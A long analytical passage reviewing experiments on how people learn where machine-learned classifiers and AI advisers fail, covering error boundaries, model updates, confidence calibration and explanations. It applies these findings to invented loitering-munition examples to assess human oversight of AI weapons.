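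Unlike many of the image recognition errors that worry the ICRC, Patriot's mistake made sense once someone explained the criteria, because a silent object descending towards a radar does resemble a missile in some ways. Crews could have learned this in an afternoon, but nobody taught them. With a machine-learned component, the engineers may have no such explanation to give, so operators have to work out for themselves where the system goes wrong.

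## Experiments on how people form expectations of learned systems

A person can form a mental model of a system by reading instructions, by watching the system handle examples, or by using it and then finding out whether it was right. Instructions for a learned component can list only the weaknesses that testers found, so crews depend more on examples and feedback. Since 2019, researchers have measured how well people learn from examples and feedback, mostly by testing members of the public on tasks unrelated to combat.

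### Mental models and error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's error boundary as what separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. This differs from its decision boundary, which separates, for example, the inputs it labels "tank" from those it labels "truck". In the simplest version, a person's mental model is a guess at the error boundary, so the person expects the classifier to be right or wrong in each case. Where the guess is mistaken, the person either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. Reliance is appropriate when the guess matches the boundary.

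The person has to guess from what she can see, which causes much of the difficulty with image recognition. A classifier works on pixel values, while an operator sees vehicles on a road. Two video frames that look identical to her can differ for the classifier, which may get one right and the other wrong. Its errors then seem random to her, even though rerunning it on both frames would give the same two answers every time. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. They add that errors can also look random because training trades accuracy on some unusual cases for a simpler general rule, or because the data lack something that affects the outcome.

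Learned systems make other unexpected errors besides misreading a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes general-purpose AI systems as prone to some failures that humans are not. For example, a model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany cannot always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" A person who knew the first fact could answer the question, so people are unlikely to think of testing for this failure. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than a generative AI system's. The study concerned choices rather than recognition, but operators probably have similar difficulty predicting how a classifier will label a tractor.

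### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

In an invented example, two image classifiers each label 100 contacts (objects detected by the sensors) and get 90 right. One fails on exactly the ten vehicles under camouflage netting. The other also fails on ten vehicles, but its errors follow no visible pattern. The operator can check any contact by studying the video, which takes time but always gives her the right answer.

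| Contacts the operator checks | Errors left if they all lie under netting and she knows it | Errors left, on average, if they have no visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the netting classifier, she needs to check only ten contacts. The patternless one saves her no work because she has to check all 100 to be sure.

A test report would give both classifiers 90%, and engineers could forecast ten errors per hundred contacts from either. By that measure the two are equally predictable, but they leave users with very different understanding. The netting classifier loses its advantage if the operator has neither been told about netting nor noticed it herself, because she will then spread her ten checks over the wrong vehicles.

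### Learning where a system fails

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can discover such rules unaided. In their game, objects with a few features, such as colour, shape and size, pass along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin judges whether each one is defective. The player either accepts Marvin's judgement or presses a "compute" button that gives the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and pressing the button earns nothing. Players see the result of each decision immediately. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so expertise could not help, and players could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

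With these payments, a player should accept only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. If the same payments applied to the invented classifiers, an operator who knew the netting rule would earn 360 cents over 100 contacts. An operator facing errors without a pattern would do best to accept everything and earn 200 cents. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance were more than nine times the reward for a correct one, the second operator should check every contact, and most people would set the penalty for striking a bus far higher than that.

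The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To exclude people who clicked carelessly, they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. This probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate people's ability to learn.

On average, the remaining workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. One worker's progress was uneven. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a red one, she started to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones. She later learned to override the blue ones, then slipped on a red one, and only after that treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. People can also generalize too far, for instance by distrusting Marvin on every small object when it fails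 only on the circles.

Workers earned more when one combination of features described the errors, such as "red and square", than when describing them took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They earned less as the number of visible features grew, since there were more possible rules to consider. With the number of visible features held constant, they earned more when the single combination included more features, because this made the errors more specific.

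Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt workers' choices the most, though not in every condition. When Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of workers who chose the best action still rose towards 100%. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, workers barely improved, and the share stayed close to half.

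The payments may partly explain that last result. A worker who had learned the rule perfectly would gain only 1 cent on average by accepting an object outside it (0.85 × 4 minus 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the clean version. Someone who pressed the button every time gave up little, so the data may not fully separate workers who had failed to learn from workers who saw no reason to take the risk. Either way, workers benefited little from an adviser that was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule.

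Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between models of similar accuracy should prefer the one whose errors are simpler and less random, and should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to get such errors. This advice has a drawback for weapons that it does not have for an assembly line, because an enemy can also learn a simple error boundary. If netting defeats the classifier, the enemy will use more netting. The crew would still know which contacts to check, but would soon have far more to check.

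Few researchers have followed this up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors. The Marvin experiments therefore remain a main source on this question, although they used coloured shapes.

### Updates that raise accuracy and break expectations

A mental model describes one version of a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same group, examines what happens when developers replace that version with a better one. In traditional software, an update is backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new. For a classifier, the researchers measure compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They found that updates with low compatibility broke the mental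 models people had built, so replacing a system with a more accurate one could make the person and the system perform worse together.

The netting classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its crew always checks vehicles under netting and accepts every other label. The manufacturer then offers two possible updates, each 95% accurate. (These figures are invented as well.)

| Version | Correct labels out of 100 | Where it fails | Share of the old version's correct labels kept | Errors left after the crew's usual checks |
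|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | Ten vehicles under netting | – | 0 |
| Update A | 95 | Five vehicles towing trailers, none under netting | 94% (85 of 90) | 5 |
| Update B | 95 | Five of the ten vehicles under netting | 100% | 0 |

Update A halves the classifier's errors but increases the crew's wrong labels from zero to five. The crew still spends its time checking the netting, where there are no longer any errors to find. Telling the crew that accuracy had risen from 90% to 95% would make matters worse by encouraging it to relax. The compatibility score is also easy to misread, because 94% sounds high, but the missing six points all fall on vehicles that the crew had learned not to check.

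Developers can reduce the problem during training by penalizing new errors on cases the old version got right. This may lower accuracy somewhat, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up so that the crew's existing knowledge still applies. The alternative is to retrain the crew after each update.

A legal reviewer who compared only the average figures would prefer either update to the original and would have no reason to choose between them. To see the danger in update A, the reviewer would need a list of the cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The reviewer could ask for this list during the new legal review that the ICRC demands after such a change, but the September 2026 text omits that review.

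Weapons may also contain several learned components that depend on one another. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied a person working with two AI agents and found that joint performance fell when the agents worked from incompatible models. An update to one component could plausibly create such a mismatch, which the operator would also have to notice.

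### Generalising from a few successes and failures

Marvin's players saw many objects of the same few kinds, but a crew will meet things it has never seen its weapon handle, so it has to generalise from familiar cases. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this with language models. They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

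For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. To collect more informative cases, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT distinguished such pairs from the rest fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which implies that people generalise in consistent ways. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changed a person's expectation about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer.

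These habits can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user might sensibly restrict the weaker model to arithmetic and get no wrong answers. The same user might trust the stronger one with all mathematics and get a third of the answers wrong if the questions were split equally among the three topics.

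The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's expectations. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For a user who demands 99% confidence, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. That difference of about 0.01 was estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that people should prefer small models for high-stakes work. The result does suggest that greater accuracy alone does not make a system's failures easier to foresee. All eight models are now out of date, and the researchers expect people's habits to change as they gain experience.

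Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute some of these habits to an assumption that whatever is hard for a human is hard for a machine. They tested this with 414 problems from a school mathematics test, on which ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%. ChatGPT's successes had no relation to how many people could solve a problem, but the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. The effect was about half as strong as among the 222 who predicted a randomly chosen person's performance (a slope of −0.32 against −0.65). A correct slope for ChatGPT would have been close to zero. Participants also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

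A crew with the same habit might watch a munition pick out a half-hidden tank at long range, which they would have found difficult themselves, and wrongly conclude that it could surely tell a bus from a tank at noon.

Experience did not fully correct the habit. In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between delegating a problem to a person and delegating it to the AI, and learned the result after each one. People were more accurate on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI was much more accurate on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use each where it was stronger. Choosing the AI for everything lowered accuracy on the easy problems by 12 points. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of the 59 participants were choosing it for everything by the end, and only 55% had found the best policy. When another 58 people saw the same AI presented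 as an impersonal black box, the shares were 15% and 73%. The experiment used only two types of task, colour-coded for the participants.

The habit can also lead people to reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux gave about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot. Some parents saw understandable misreadings of the question, and others saw mistakes that no person would make. Confidence in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more among parents who saw the second type, and 39% of them asked for a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of the others. Few parents in either group went on to use it, about six (1.3%) of those who saw the second type and fifteen (3.3%) of the others.

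A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as errors increased, but did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of how well AI would perform for them slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

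The two sets of results are compatible if people's behaviour can differ from their expectations, or if the pattern in the diagrams was unusually easy to see. Anthis and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation. People may not mind a machine that makes mistakes in strange places if they can see clearly where those places are, as with a pocket calculator. This fits the Marvin results, in which the simplicity of the error boundary mattered and its resemblance to human error played no part.

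The bids also changed little. A participant who expected to do as well as the tool had in the demonstration should have valued it at up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual drop was 6 cents, though participants' doubts about their own ability to instruct the tool may have lowered the higher bids. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) likewise found that people revise their expectations of an AI system cautiously. They also tend to form one overall opinion, which depends on the order in which they saw its successes and failures, and rely on that opinion more than on the system's actual performance. A single opinion is of little use with the netting classifier, because the operator needs to trust it on some vehicles and not on others.

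People may learn less from a machine's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 participants identical runs of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Higher success rates raised expectations most when participants believed the forecaster was human. For a weapon, such caution could keep a crew from trusting a classifier after a lucky week, but it would also make the crew slower to learn what the classifier does well.

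### Misses and false alarms in a drone task

The closest of these experiments to military work involved monitoring drones. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants an automated aid that warned of collisions and was prone either to miss real dangers or to raise false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when such an aid gives a warning, from reliance, which means holding back when it is silent. Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss dangers and relied more on the aid that tended to raise false alarms. Both patterns make sense, since an aid that rarely raises false alarms deserves attention when it warns, and one that warns too readily has probably missed little when it is silent.

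People can therefore learn which type of error to expect and act accordingly, at least when the errors are as noticeable as they were here. Participants' trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids, so a commander who asked a crew only how much it trusted a system would not learn which type of error the crew was guarding against. The study does not show whether participants could have learned where errors occur. A munition's operator most needs to know this, and it is harder to learn than a system's tendency to warn too often.

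### Feedback in combat

Learning in the Marvin game depended entirely on prompt and truthful feedback, and combat provides much less of it. The crew of a loitering munition may not learn what the weapon hit until days later, if ever. Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 were too few for any crew to learn the system's weaknesses from its own firing.

Suppose a crew using the netting classifier finds out the truth about one contact in ten, chosen at random. If the classifier makes ten errors in 100 contacts, the crew will hear of one on average, and there is about a one in three chance (0.9 to the power of ten) that it will hear of none. A player in the Marvin game would have seen all ten, and so would have had more errors to learn from.

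False reports may do more harm than missing ones. Suppose the crew receives a report on every contact, but 15% of the reports are wrong. The classifier still fails on every vehicle under netting and on no others, but in the reports it appears to fail on 85% of the vehicles under netting and 15% of the rest. These are the same rates as in the condition where the workers barely improved, so bad reporting can make an error boundary with no exceptions as hard to learn as a noisy one. Delayed reports are also a problem, because by the time they arrive the crew may be using an updated classifier with different errors.

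The experiments are therefore more informative when people fail than when they succeed. If attentive players with instant, accurate feedback cannot learn a noisy pattern, a crew is unlikely to learn it from scattered reports under fire. When a player does learn that Marvin fails on small circles, that is much weaker evidence of what a crew could learn in a war.

Even the failures should be interpreted cautiously. The players had one short session, small sums at stake, and nobody to tell them the rule. Soldiers train for months and can be highly motivated, and engineers who have discovered the netting problem can explain it to them. An armed force can also give crews good feedback outside combat by showing them recorded contacts whose true identity it knows. Crews will learn the right lessons only if the recordings resemble what the weapon will encounter, and an enemy who has noticed the netting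 problem has a strong reason to change what the weapon encounters.

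## Experiments on displays, confidence scores and explanations

A crew that gets little feedback in combat has to learn a weapon's weak points beforehand or see them on a display during use. Designers can show what the weapon is doing, give a confidence score for each label it assigns, or explain the label. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on civilians, and their findings depend heavily on what they measured.

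A display, confidence score or explanation may make an operator feel that she understands a system, help her predict what it will do, or help her and the system make better decisions together. One of these can improve while the others stay the same or get worse. The ICRC's argument depends on prediction, because users have to anticipate what a weapon will strike. The feeling of understanding has no legal value of its own, and it does harm if an operator who wrongly believes she understands the weapon stops checking.

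Researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects intrusions into drones, used questionnaires to measure operators' trust and compared each operator's decisions before and after seeing the interface. Unlike a trust rating, such a comparison can reveal over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice.

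### What an interface can tell an operator

An interface is the set of screens, alerts and controls a person uses to watch and direct a weapon. If the weapon is far away, the operator perceives it and its surroundings only through the interface. Puscas writes that an interface should let the operator observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. The table applies this to the invented loitering munition.

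| Content | What the crew might see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Automatic mode, two hours of fuel, classifier version 3 | Crews overlook changes of mode |
| Target criteria | "Selects tanks and self-propelled guns" | A learned classifier has no written rule, so the list omits what it confuses with them |
| Confidence | "Tank, 80%" | The number may be wrong in new conditions |
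| Reasons | A highlighted gun barrel in the video | The highlight may not show what produced the label |
| Forecast | "Dive in 40 seconds; four wrong selections expected on this road" | The forecast needs an up-to-date count of the traffic |
| Warning of untested conditions | "Light level below tested range" | Some new conditions have no simple measurement |

A system's current state is the easiest thing to display, and crews often need it. Puscas cites studies in which partly automated cars crashed because drivers overestimated how automated the car was at that moment. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 made a similar mistake about his system's mode. However, a display can show only what the equipment measures. The misaligned Tor vehicle near Tehran would have needed a second north reference to warn its crew.

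A light meter and a record of the tested light levels would be enough to warn the crew at dusk that conditions are untested. Warning them about unfamiliar objects, such as tractors pulling irrigation pipes, requires a statistical detector that compares each image with the training images. Suppose such a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones, and one scene in 100 is unfamiliar. In 1,000 scenes it would flag nine unfamiliar ones and about 50 familiar ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. Participants in the drone-monitoring experiment complied less with an aid that raised many false alarms, and a crew would probably do the same.

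States ask for "understandable" interfaces, and Puscas thinks designers can easily misread this as a request for simple ones. Many of the engineers she cites believe a simple display hides a system's complexity from its users without reducing it. A green light that means "target confirmed" is easy to understand, but the crew would learn no more from it about how the munition performs at dusk than they did from the figure "90% detection".

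### Chen's model of agent transparency

Jessie Chen, then at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the work on a model that many military experiments have since used. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator comprehend the intent, performance, plans and reasoning of an agent, meaning software that recommends or takes actions. The munition can again illustrate the model's three levels.

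- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. "Tracking vehicle 7; dive in 40 seconds."
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. "Labelled a self-propelled gun because of a long object at the front."
- **Level 3** covers projected outcomes and their uncertainty. "At this light level, about seven in ten selections on this road are civilian vehicles."

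The levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require a display to follow this sequence, and suggest that when time is short an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The munition's crew could abort the dive based on the level 3 message without knowing anything about barrels.

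According to Chen and colleagues, transparency should lower trust when a display reveals that an agent is unreliable. A good display should make operators accept the agent's correct suggestions more often and its wrong ones less often. The model also allows for a case that simpler accounts leave out, in which an operator rightly overrides a suggestion but replaces it with another wrong choice. They expected extra information to increase workload, because operators have more to read.

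### Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles

Australian researchers have tested the model with a task in which participants choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, weighing fuel consumption, other capabilities and the surroundings. A program called the Recommender proposes one of the vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender was right 75% of the time. Some displays gave roughly level 1 information and others gave all three levels. Participants with the fuller display were better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The researchers also showed some participants a confidence score, which did not help.

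The benefit was modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study in which 73 students each completed 150 missions, cites an effect of 0.43 standard deviations from the same researchers' earlier experiments. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left out the level 1 display because it had consistently led to poor outcomes.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested the effect of giving participants more information with and without a recommendation. More information made participants faster, lowered their reported workload and raised their trust, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most without one. The result is some evidence against the idea that a well-informed operator could manage without the machine's advice.

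These findings largely confirm American ones from a decade ago. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that was wrong in three of eight missions. Their performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported better performance and higher perceived trustworthiness across its studies. The evidence base was small, however, and DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm, once counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency.

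None of these results shows the predicted increase in workload, and Gegoff and colleagues found a decrease. The results on trust are harder to interpret. Trust rose in the 2016 study even though the agent was wrong 37.5% of the time, so the higher ratings do not prove that participants judged it correctly. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) gives better evidence that they did, because trust stopped rising once the display included the agent's uncertainty.

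These experiments measured joint decisions and feelings such as trust, and did not focus on whether participants could forecast the agent's next error. Their agents also differ from an image classifier. The Recommender combines listed capabilities according to listed weights, so a display can show its actual calculation, and a participant can see that it has overlooked something. The 2016 agent went wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, which participants could compare with the plan. Nobody can display a neural network's calculation in a form that an operator could check in the same way. The results therefore support transparent displays more strongly for planning software and a weapon's hand-written parts than for its learned parts.

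### Confidence scores and calibration

Classifiers usually attach a percentage to each label. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right. Of 100 labels scored at 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the classifier is overconfident.

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless. If the netting classifier, which fails on ten contacts in 100, scored every contact at 90%, it would be calibrated, but the scores wouldn't show the operator which ten to check. She needs high scores for the bare vehicles and low ones for the netted vehicles.

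A badly calibrated confidence score can still be informative. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct misleading scores. The researchers created overconfident, underconfident and reversed scores, all designed so that an ideal observer who had worked out the pattern could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. A crew could in principle use such a score, but it would need feedback to discover the pattern.

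The confidence scores of modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which cites a 2017 study by Chuan Guo and colleagues. Engineers can correct much of this by adjusting the scores against labelled examples. The correction is valid for cases that resemble those examples.

Calibration can fail in new conditions in two ways. In tests with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, another invented classifier labels 40% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones "military, 80%". An armed force then uses the classifier on the same road as the munition.

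| Setting | Military vehicles with this label | Civilian vehicles with this label | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, 1,000 of each kind | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Road by day, 10 military and 20 civilian | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Road at dusk, 2 military and 50 civilian | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| Road at dusk, if poor light doubles the civilian rate to 20% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

In the second and third rows, the classifier treats each vehicle exactly as it did in the tests, and only the mix of traffic has changed. A crew that knows the mix can correct the score. The tests gave odds of four to one in favour of "military", and multiplying these by the ratio on the road (2 to 50) gives 0.16 to one, or 14%. The fall to 7% comes from the images themselves, so nobody can calculate it without labelled images taken at dusk. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google showed this kind of failure in 2019 by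 distorting test images with noise, blur and similar effects. Calibration worsened as the distortions grew, even for methods that had worked well on clean images.

Experiments on showing people such scores have produced mixed results. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low scores reduced participants' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer over a diagnosis. That is sensible if the low scores mark the cases the AI gets wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence only weakly predicted whether people changed their answers to quiz questions, and in the unmanned-vehicle task the score did not help.

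Better calibration may not produce better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes the question as relatively under-explored and cites a 2022 finding that people decided more accurately when an AI overstated its confidence, presumably because they otherwise made too little use of its advice. A designer who cared only about average accuracy might therefore inflate the confidence scores. This would be indefensible for a weapon, because a commander weighing civilian harm against military advantage needs the true expected number of wrong strikes.

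Puscas raises the problem that even an accurate confidence score leaves the operator with a judgement to make. If a display gives an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target, the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% consists of. A mistake would waste a munition if the 13% is mostly enemy lorries, but kill passengers if it is mostly buses. Naming the most likely alternative on the display would help more than giving a more precise percentage.

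### Explanations of individual outputs

An explanation is meant to show why a system gave a particular output. Puscas describes LIME, a popular technique that makes small changes to an input and observes how the output changes. If covering the barrel in an image sharply lowers the score for "gun", the software reports the barrel as important. She notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that the explainability of object detectors often degrades when data differ from those used in training. An explanation may therefore fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the classifier, when a crew needs it most.

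The latest experiments provide little evidence that explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written rationale increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without the rationale and 37.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

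In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on predictions, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. Accuracy did not meaningfully change.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, yet their confidence rose. The AI had a record of about 76% correct, so they would have done much better by copying it. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the result needs repeating, but it is a clear case of people feeling that they understand more without making better decisions.

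These results mostly confirm a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the Marvin game. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations also made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. In the 2026 rationale experiment, however, the increase in acceptance was mainly for correct recommendations.

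The most instructive older study, also published in 2021, is by Forouzan Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, because it directly measured how well people could forecast a model's estimates. In most of its experiments, which had about 3,800 participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model forecast its estimates best, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. Participants who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, possibly because the display gave them too much to attend to.

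Forecasting improved in that experiment, but joint decisions did not. This is a problem for the ICRC's argument, which assumes that a user who can forecast a weapon's behaviour will use it better. A reasonable reply is that the participants learned to forecast the model's output, whereas a crew needs to forecast its errors, and knowing how a model weights bathrooms does not immediately reveal where the weighting goes wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing crews how a model works in the hope that they will infer its limits, but not against telling them the limits.

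Explanations can help if they make checking easy. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that people relied less on wrong advice about solving mazes when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze. Highlighting a suspected barrel might help in this way when the video is sharp, since the operator can see at once whether it is a barrel or a pipe. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The researchers did not assign people to use one or the other, so people who were already cautious may have been more likely to use the evidence. Still, the finding is a reason to keep the raw video next to the label.

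### Making users think first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried a different approach. They suspected that people accept explanations without examining them, so they built interfaces that make people think first. One made participants decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. The 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who used these interfaces accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who just saw a suggestion with an explanation.

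Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An armed force that chose its displays based on crews' preferences could therefore pick the one that led to the most mistakes. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a crew might improve on average while some members gained nothing.

### The American explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Its teams developed explanation methods and tested them on users, and David Gunning and colleagues summarised the results in a 2021 retrospective. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong and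 especially helpful in unusual cases.

Most of the later evidence is less hopeful. The 2026 experiments contradict that last finding, because written explanations did not help participants catch errors. The difference may come from the type of explanation. Highlighting the wrong part of a picture can expose a mistake, whereas a fluent paragraph can make a mistake sound reasonable. If so, designers of weapon interfaces should be especially wary of adding a language model that writes justifications for a target.

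### Two meta-analyses

Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues have published two meta-analyses on people working with AI, each pooling the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) mostly covered older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and code the studies, and they plan to keep updating the results. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the person and the AI together did worse than the comparison.

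| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments | 420 papers, generative AI only |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over the person alone |

The main result has held up. AI helps people, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss among its newest studies, from 2022 and 2023, which suggested the problem was fading. The 2026 figure, from an almost entirely different set of studies, is not evidence of fading.

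The two analyses disagree about explanations. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention. The 2026 analysis found an association between explanations and larger gains over people working alone. The paper describes this result as exploratory, because studies that provided explanations may have differed in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

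Explanations could also produce such gains without improving anyone's understanding. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their average score. The rates from the 2026 rationale experiment illustrate this, if we assume for simplicity that overriding wrong advice always leads to the right answer. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly 63.9% of the time without explanations and 67.2% with them. With one that is right 31% of the time, like the munition's selections at dusk, the figures would be 49.3% and 49.1%, so the benefit would disappear when the crew most needs to reject the machine's choice.

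The 2024 analysis also found that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. A crew that recognises vehicles well might therefore get more from a classifier than a crew that needs the classifier to tell a tank from a lorry at long range.

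The −0.54 describes average performance on tasks that researchers chose, so it is not enough reason to remove the operator whenever the AI scores better in tests. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. However, defenders of human oversight cannot assume that people will do better in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* reports a 2021 study by Han Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone on three tasks with examples unlike its training data.

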